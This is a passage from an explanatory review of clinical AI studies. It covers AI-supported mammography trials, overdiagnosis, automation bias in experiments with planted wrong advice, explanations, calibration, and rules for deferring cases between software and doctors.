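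In the AI group, the safety net appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them and kept their original judgement in the other 1,156. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and could have caught some of them. The design still seems good, because the radiologist first forms an independent opinion and the software interrupts only when its result differs.

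Unlike the safety-net alert, the normal tag appears before the radiologist reads the examination. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, so even a short reading can sometimes correct the software. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias to reduce false alarms.

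After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without.

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment because women were not randomly assigned to groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer to report on it, and radiologists chose their viewer case by case. Some used Vara's viewer for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, partly because the old software had a better zoom and made conferences easier. As a result, the comparison group contained more suspicious examinations, and some of its radiologists had already seen in the worklist that Vara's software had not tagged these as normal.

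The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the software's tag. Before this adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the comparison group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and afterwards it had fewer. The researchers tested their method in simulations and with a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none, so the adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth than the raw ones. But accepting them requires trusting the statistical model in a way that MASAI's results don't. Vara staff also co-wrote the paper.

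PRAIM included 119 radiologists, mammography machines from five manufacturers and three updates of the AI models, all in ordinary practice. This breadth supports the view that MASAI's gain in detection was not limited to southwest Sweden. PRAIM does not yet provide evidence about interval cancers.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have caused the patient any symptoms. A woman with an overdiagnosed breast cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy she doesn't need, and neither she nor her doctor can tell that it was unnecessary. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward by two years. Others may be due to chance or overdiagnosis.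 The number of cancers at later rounds should help to distinguish these explanations, because earlier detection should reduce that number.

Hernström and colleagues reply that the extra cancers seem worth treating. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the control group, but each group had only 3 of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. About half of the additional in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade. The researchers accept that the nine additional intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis.

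This answer is decent but incomplete. The largest increase among invasive cancers was also in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and these tumours tend to grow slowly. The German data, from PRAIM, are more worrying. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore in situ. Eisemann and colleagues say that some of these might have become invasive before the next screening round, and that the balance will only become clear after two or three years of follow-up.

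### One program and one type of machine

MASAI tested one version of one program on images from one manufacturer's machines. Hernström and colleagues list this among the trial's limitations, along with Sweden's unusually low recall rates and the lack of data on ethnicity. They suggest that other studies may have found smaller gains because the software or the way of using it differed, so a hospital buying another product can't assume it will get the same results.

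A new version of the same product may behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. It was no better on interval cancers, where each version gave its highest score to about 45%. Under MASAI's rules, a difference like this changes how many women with cancer get a second reader. Google's system needed new thresholds when researchers tried it at other British sites.

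### Trials under way

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should answer part of this question. It began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The New Statesman reports that four AI companies are taking part at 30 planned sites.

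The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigns women to three groups. In the first, two experts read the images as usual. In the second, one expert reads them, and the AI then looks for anything the expert missed. In the third, the AI reads the images first, and those with a low likelihood of cancer go to one expert while those with a high likelihood go to two. This third arrangement is close to MASAI's. Comparing it directly with the second may show whether AI helps more before or after the human reading, which comparing MASAI with PRAIM can't settle.

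The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page lists the trial's primary outcomes as the detection rate and the recall rate. Neither can distinguish useful detection from overdiagnosis. The researchers will follow the women for another four years to see who develops cancer. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, told the BBC that the team wants to avoid both needless recalls and the overdiagnosis of milder disease.

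Other randomised trials are running in Norway and Australia, and some Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

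### Who has the final decision when AI sets the number of readers

A radiologist made the decision about every woman in MASAI, so radiologists formally kept final authority. But the program's score determined whether one or two people would read the images before anyone had looked at them. No clinician reviewed that step for individual women, as with the filtering and deferral rules in the X-ray example.

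A radiologist who was unsure about a low-scoring image could ask for a consensus meeting. The single reader could therefore overrule the program's score, but had no practical way to make up for the missing second reader. Double reading helps most when the first reader has missed a tumour, and a radiologist who has noticed nothing has no reason to ask for a meeting.

A good reply to this objection is that no clinician chooses the number of readers under standard double reading either. A guideline requires two for every woman, although the second reading makes no difference for nearly all of them. With a risk score, the second reader is assigned to the group of mammograms that contains most of the cancers, and MASAI found more cancers this way. A patient who cares more about the result than the procedure might well prefer this approach.

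It is harder to notice when the arrangement starts to fail, for instance after a software update. A programme could ask a second radiologist to check a random sample of low-risk images, but in PRAIM radiologists found about one cancer in every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. At that rate, a check of 1,000 examinations would find no cancer about seven times out of eight. A programme would need very large samples or several years of interval cancer records to learn that its software had become worse.

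EDITH's information sheet tells women that at least two human experts will make the "final decisions about cancer detection", but also says that one expert will check the images if the AI finds a low likelihood of cancer. These statements are consistent only if the first is mainly about recalls, which go to arbitration. A woman in the third group whose images score low can get a normal result from one expert, and a cancer is missed when a woman who has it gets a normal result.

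## Radiologists shown wrong AI ratings

Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial often overruled the software's strongest warnings. The trial could not show how often they agreed with the software when it was wrong, because nobody knew at the time which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure this by showing radiologists old mammograms with known correct readings and deliberately adding errors to the advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023).

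### Twelve planted errors

The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale for what a breast image shows. Category 1 means nothing to report. Category 2 is a harmless finding, such as a simple cyst, and category 3 is a finding that is very probably harmless but needs another look, usually after six months. Category 4 is suspicious and category 5 is almost certainly cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy. Radiologists use category 0 when they need more images to decide. The step from 3 to 4 matters much more to the patient than the step from 4 to 5, because it normally leads to a biopsy instead of a later check.

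The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, the screen also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

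| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three of the 12 mammograms right, and a very experienced one got five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most biased towards suggested categories that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 among the very experienced. The very experienced group had only five people, so how much their experience protected them is quite uncertain.

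### What a made-up AI can show

No radiologist rated the images without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The difference between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 20. If they would have rated 75% correctly, nearly all of the difference comes from the harm done by wrong advice.

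*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the supposed AI was also wrong far more often than products in clinical use. The inexperienced group's overall accuracy works out to about 62% with 30% of suggestions wrong. It would be about 77% if only 5% were wrong and the group behaved the same way. But they might behave differently, since people check a highly reliable system less closely.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a fairly good reason to trust the system. Software that is right 70% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so anyone who noticed the streak could sensibly conclude that the system was more accurate than that. Some of the deference in this experiment was probably reasonable trust in a system that then became less accurate, as hospital software could after an update.

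The radiologists' readings also didn't affect any patient's care. Dratsch told RSNA that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions, so the same radiologists might defer less to the AI in a clinic. They might also be more tired and hurried there, which could have the opposite effect. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but its results are a poor estimate of how often that happens.

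### Heatmaps that gave the model away

Dratsch also suggested teaching users how a system reaches its answers. In its guidance, the FDA similarly asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The hope is that a doctor who can see a bad reason behind a prediction will ignore the prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician was to work through two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions.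 For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that counted most towards the prediction. When an ordinary model correctly predicted pneumonia, the heatmap might highlight the lung. With the age-biased model, it highlighted bones such as the collarbones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so a clinician needs no training in machine learning to see that this is the wrong area.

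On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The interval is compatible with heatmaps undoing more than half the damage or making it slightly worse, so the university's claim that the explanations did not help clinicians recover is more definite than the result supports. But the study is strong evidence against heatmaps bringing clinicians back to their unaided accuracy.

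Jabbour and colleagues also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, so we can estimate a rough break-even point. Without heatmaps, the model would lower overall accuracy if it were biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%).

Jabbour thinks the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not why that area mattered, so the doctor has to guess. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that most such explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Even a doctor who reads the heatmap correctly may therefore misunderstand how the model works.

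### Written explanations for skin images

A written explanation is easier to follow than a heatmap, but it can also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four ways of showing a model's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for the prediction whether the prediction was right or wrong.

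In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The model was wrong about two of the 12. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the model's advice.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
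| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Gains and losses both increase down the table. People followed the model more when the display was more persuasive, but there is no sign that they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one case the model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the text described a mismatch in shape between the mole's two halves. A lay reader could check that this looked true but could not know that it was weak evidence of melanoma.

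The written explanations still did best overall, with an average gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. Based on the figures in the table, the model would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time before the explanations did worse than the prediction alone. So the study gives no simple reason to remove explanations if the aim is for lay people to get more answers right. A better objection is that average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad.

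In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI advice, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained least from the written explanations (17.7 points, against 25.8 for the prediction alone), though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

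That conclusion goes too far, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who could not identify a rash and then adopted the AI's wrong answer would show no decline in accuracy, even though the study was meant to detect this kind of deference.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that expertise helps, but the measure has a related weakness. It counts people as deferential if they gave correct answers only where the AI was correct, which would include someone who ignored the AI but didn't know the answers to the two images it got wrong. If those images were no harder than the rest, a person with the physicians' unaided accuracy would get both wrong 78% of the time just from not knowing the answers. For the lay participants in the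 easier task, the figure would be about 9%.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors can also discover that a model is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

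| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

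By following the AI's labels, the physicians missed much of the evidence they needed to see that it was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. About 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients went untreated, and for that group the average judgement was almost exactly right.

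The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without the drug, the same rate as with it. Physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47 out of 100, although it had no effect.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no information on whether anyone had validated the AI. They are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor could reasonably give more weight to a tested system than to a few dozen patients. But the last question was how well the drug had worked, and the physicians could answer that from the recoveries alone.

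The effect may also have little to do with AI. The researchers had already found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not present the classification as AI-based. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Missed cancers, false alarms and experienced readers

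*Automation bias in action*, published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested the older mammography result with a real commercial program, Lunit. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme judged 60 cases on their own, then judged them again six weeks later with Lunit's prompts. On cancers that the program had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked, and its results support their main finding. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, which suggests that experience offers little protection.

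The program's false alarms, however, did not lead to more commission errors. When it wrongly marked healthy women's images, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with AI, even though the program had put three prompts on it. The prompts' low suspicion scores, 10% and 35%, may have reassured the readers. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, suggested BI-RADS categories that were too high did mislead radiologists, especially inexperienced ones. Readers can simply copy a suggested category, but they still have to judge what a marked area shows.

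The order of the rounds may also explain part of the 2026 result, because the readers always did the AI round second. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what happened. The program was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, an unrealistic error rate like the one in the older experiment. A tool can harm readers on the cases it gets wrong while helping them overall. RSNA reports another study in which 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support across 150 mammograms.

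Later results on explanations are somewhat more favorable than Jabbour's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when it came with explanations, although 20 of them did worse. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmap-style explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

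These averages combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Explanations could raise them just by making doctors follow good advice more often, as happened with the lay participants judging moles. An earlier study of dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased their trust in the system, which helps only when the system is reliable. Timing may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in the skin study, physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the written explanations before making their own diagnosis. Judging whether explanations work as a safeguard requires separate results for the AI's mistakes, and in Jabbour's study those results showed no clear benefit.

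## Giving doctors a probability, or only the uncertain cases

Neither heatmaps nor written reasons reliably helped doctors notice when a model was wrong. Another approach uses the model's uncertainty. A hospital can show doctors a probability instead of a verdict, so that they look harder at a 55% than at a 97%. Or it can let the software decide the cases with confident scores and send doctors only the rest. Both approaches depend on accurate probabilities.

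### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a probability x of disease, a share x have the disease. In symbols, P(disease | score = x) = x for every score x. The table shows a calibration check of an invented model on 1,000 patients.

| Predicted | Patients | Patients with the disease | Observed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 200 | 24 | 12% | 2 |
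| 30% | 120 | 24 | 20% | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size: ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − predicted_b|, where n_b is the number of patients in group b and N is the total. Here it is only 3.2 percentage points, mainly because 600 patients have a score of 2%. The model is off by 20 points for the 80 patients with scores of 60% or 90%, who are the most likely to get treatment.

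Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 101 of 1,000 patients were sick, a model that gave every patient a score of 10.1% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores would not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

A model can also lose its calibration when it moves to another hospital. Bayes' rule shows why, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

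posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a model is calibrated at a clinic where 5% of patients have lung cancer (odds of 1 to 19), and it gives one X-ray a score of 32% (odds of 9 to 19). The evidence in the image then has a likelihood ratio of 9. The software would print the same 32% at other sites, but at a referral centre where 20% of patients have cancer (odds of 1 to 4), the probability should be 69% (odds of 9 to 4). In a screening programme where 1% have it (odds of 1 to 99), the probability should be about 8% (odds of 9 to 99).

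A hospital that knows its own base rate can correct this with one multiplication. Differences in scanners, in the mix of early and late disease, or in the definition of a case are harder to correct for because they change the likelihood ratio.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 66-year-old woman with the cough had a score of 32%. Suppose her radiologist, knowing her age and symptoms, would put the chance of cancer at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) before opening the image. Adding the model's evidence gives odds of 9 to 9, or 50%.

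That is correct only if the radiologist hasn't looked at the X-ray. Suppose the radiologist has looked, and the pale spot is a kind six times more common in patients with cancer. The odds are now 6 to 9, or 40%. Multiplying again by 9 for the model's score gives 54 to 9, or 86%. This is much too high if the model's score comes largely from the same pale spot.

The radiologist needs a narrower likelihood ratio. Among patients whose X-rays already look like this to a radiologist, how much more often does the model give such a score to those with cancer? With r for the radiologist's reading and m for the model's score, the full rule is:

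posterior odds = prior odds × P(r | cancer) / P(r | no cancer) × P(m | cancer, r) / P(m | no cancer, r)

If the last ratio is 1.5, the right answer is 50%. The ratio can also be below 1. Suppose spots that look this suspicious usually score about 60%. A score of 32% is then mildly reassuring, and a ratio of 0.5 lowers the chance of cancer from 40% to 25%. A radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence would raise the estimate when they should lower it.

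*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when this mistake makes AI advice harmful. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Advice helps when the person and the AI share little evidence. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong AI helps. When they share a lot, it is always better for one of them to decide alone, first the person and then, once it has improved enough, the AI.

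They also find that AI alone eventually performs best in every case, provided the AI keeps improving and people do not get any better at using it. The second condition is a strong assumption, since doctors can be trained, but somebody would have to show that the training works.

### 227 radiologists and a model that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgment. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray only, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with AI probabilities, or all three. For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to give a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

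The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The standard for a correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital.

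The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, agreed with this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist's reading would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

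AI advice helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and harmed when its probability was in the middle range. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated what the radiologists were doing instead, using this equation:

log(reported odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

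If the radiologists had used the evidence correctly, b and d would both be 1, and the likelihood ratio would allow for the overlap. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the ratio ignored the overlap. So the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion, and also treated its prediction as independent evidence.

For the woman with the cough, these weights turn the radiologist's 40% into about 55%. If the correct probability is 50%, the two mistakes nearly cancel out. If it is 25%, the radiologist has moved in the wrong direction, and giving the AI little weight only makes the error smaller.

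The researchers sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect them, then checked how the average distance from the experts' answer changed.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

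The gains and losses nearly cancel out, which explains how radiologists could partly follow a good model's predictions without improving.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed case costs less than $100. If it costs far more, a radiologist should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. They conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

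This is the best experiment on the question, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it. The main analysis covers only two broad findings. The reference standard is the opinion of five experts, so a correct finding by the model would count as wrong if the experts had missed it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists who could see a risk score found more cancers than those working without AI, so doctors can do better with AI when the programme is designed well.

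Some radiologists may also be better than others at using advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data across 15 findings and found average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of difference in calibration, plausibly because people who know when they are unsure also know when to take advice. But the result is fragile, because the association could easily have been due to chance when Martin measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of a simpler gap between confidence and accuracy.

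### When people must decide and when they need not

Two of the economists went on to study how best to divide cases between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used fact-checking instead of medicine and asked online participants to judge whether statements were true. They measured V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x that the statement is true. Software that just follows the AI probability is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so at x = 0.95 it is right 95% of the time. If people shown that same probability are right only 88% of the time, it is better to let the software decide without them.

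The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probability for those uncertain cases added almost nothing. When a person had to decide every case, showing them the exact probability worked best, though a simple three-level signal did about as well. A second experiment confirmed these predictions to within 1.6 percentage points.

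The participants also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason from the one estimated for radiologists. They gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement. Telling doctors that a model is accurate may therefore do little if the problem is that they overrate their own reading.

The 2026 version of the paper also estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some cases would still go to people, but the combined system would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This may not carry over to medicine, because a doctor can examine the patient and a fact-checker can do nothing equivalent. But it suggests that a good division of labour can become outdated within two years.

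### Deferral as a rule

A deferral rule compares the losses to expect from each decision-maker. For a case with score z, the software keeps the case if

E[loss from the model's decision | z] < E[loss from the doctor's decision | z]

and otherwise the doctor decides. A hospital can add the cost of the doctor's time to the right-hand side, which moves more cases to the software.

Suppose a hospital has past X-rays with the model's score, the doctor's reading and the final diagnosis. Among 200 images that scored between 30% and 50%, the model got 70 wrong and the doctors got 40 wrong, so doctors decide future cases in this range. Among 2,000 images that scored under 2%, the model got 6 wrong and the doctors got 10 wrong, so the software decides future cases in that range.

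This result depends on treating all errors as equal, and whoever decides how to weight them is making a medical decision about every one of these patients. Suppose the model's 6 errors were all missed cancers, while the doctors missed 3 cancers and raised 7 false alarms. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model's loss is 120 and the doctors' is 67, so all 2,000 images should go to doctors after all.

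The number of patients deferred to doctors can depend heavily on the design of the rule. An early algorithm in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) took the model's uncertainty into account. In a test on fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for an older method with the same overall performance.

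### CoDoC

The best-known medical deferral system is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. Most of the team worked at Google. CoDoC takes the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model, without reading the images itself, and decides whether to accept the model's answer or pass the case to clinicians, who then read it without AI. A hospital can therefore use it with a commercial product that it has no permission to change.

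CoDoC needs past cases with an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis to build the rule. It estimates how often clinicians were right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients, and smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases don't decide the result. It uses them to calculate whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score. Earlier methods searched for the best pair of cut-offs. With few cases, many pairs fit the past equally well, with no good reason to choose one over another. When Dvijotham and colleagues had plenty of data, both methods gave nearly the same results.

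The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Other tests used mammograms from a New York hospital and chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, double reading, set to find more cancers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 95.1% |
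| UK, double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| New York, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Dhaka, third of five AI products | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

In the British data, CoDoC matched or beat double reading with about a third of the readings. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. The New York sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers, so the difference between the AI's 86.7% and the radiologists' 96.7% is about three women. A case there counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Biopsies usually follow a radiologist's suspicion, so this rule probably makes the radiologists look better than they were.

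In Dhaka, radiologists and five commercial AI products read X-rays from about 24,000 people. CoDoC improved three of the products but not the two most accurate. To remove practical obstacles, the researchers then let CoDoC's rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. It still barely improved on those two products. The radiologists may have been right in some cases where the AI was wrong, but the scores gave no way of finding those cases.

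CoDoC also did well at a second American site, where the diagnostic model was less accurate because the patients differed from those it was trained on. After training on local cases, CoDoC sent radiologists more of the images that the model handled badly, and sensitivity was 6.9 points higher than with radiologists alone (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2). This is encouraging, but someone had to know that the population had changed and collect new cases with confirmed diagnoses.

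All of these tests were simulations on old readings. The radiologists had read the deferred cases as part of their ordinary work, mixed in with easy ones. In a real clinic, they would know that the software had rated every case they received as uncertain. They might recall more women, slow down, or get tired sooner, and the figures in the table don't measure these effects.

### Deferral studies since CoDoC

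A 2025 study of liver scarring on CT scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, used a similar approach. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, which is severe scarring, and the model was better at early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%, helped by the fact that each was better at a recognisable kind of case.

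*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used the chest X-rays from the 227-radiologist experiment to test a rule with three options. The rule could accept the AI's answer, send the case to a doctor alone, or send it to a doctor with the AI's advice. Accuracy was 92.0% for AI alone, 91.9% for doctors alone and 92.3% for doctors with AI. An ordinary rule with two options did no better, but the rule with three options reached 97.5% and sent 38% of cases to doctors.

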